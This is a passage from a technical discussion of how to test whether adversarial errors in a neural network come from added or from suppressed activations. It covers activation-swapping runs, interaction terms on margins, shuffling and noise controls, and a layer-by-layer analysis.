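| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Lost activity causes the error, as in the disruption account |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The error needs both kinds of change |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Either kind of change is enough |

Swapping both should always reproduce the attack. If it doesn't, either the code has a mistake or some information bypasses the layer, for example through a skip connection.

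The same runs also show whether removing a change repairs the error. Removing the increases from the attacked activations leaves h + Δ⁻, which is also what you get by adding only the decreases to the clean activations. In the first row, then, adding the increases is enough to cause the error, and removing them is enough to repair it.

The margins give more detail than the labels. If M is the margin in each run, the interaction between the two kinds of change is

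M(both) − M(increases) − M(decreases) + M(clean)

Suppose the clean margin is 2, the increases alone or the decreases alone lower it to 0.5, and both together lower it to −1. Each alone lowers the margin by 1.5, and the interaction is −1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 0, so they contribute equally and independently. If the interaction is far from zero, there is no unique way to divide the drop in the margin between them.

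The first row wouldn't show that the increases raised the wrong class's score, because added activity can also lower the true class's score. Recording both scores would help. Repeating the test with sparse autoencoder features instead of single units would also help. If the two versions disagreed, the result would depend on the choice of directions.

The network might also fail only because h + Δ⁺ contains more activity than any real image produces. As a control, we could shuffle the increases among the layer's units without changing their sizes. If the shuffled increases changed the label just as often, the amount of added activity would matter more than which units received it. Xie and colleagues' idea of scattered, spurious activity would then look more plausible than a precise signal for the wrong class. We could also scale the activation changes from random noise to the length of the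 adversarial change, then split them into increases and decreases in the same way.

Running the test at every layer could show how one kind of change leads to the other. If the increases alone caused the error in early layers, but the decreases alone caused it in late layers, the attack probably added activity early on that later suppressed the clean signal. The overpowering account would then fit the early layers, and the disruption account would fit the late ones.
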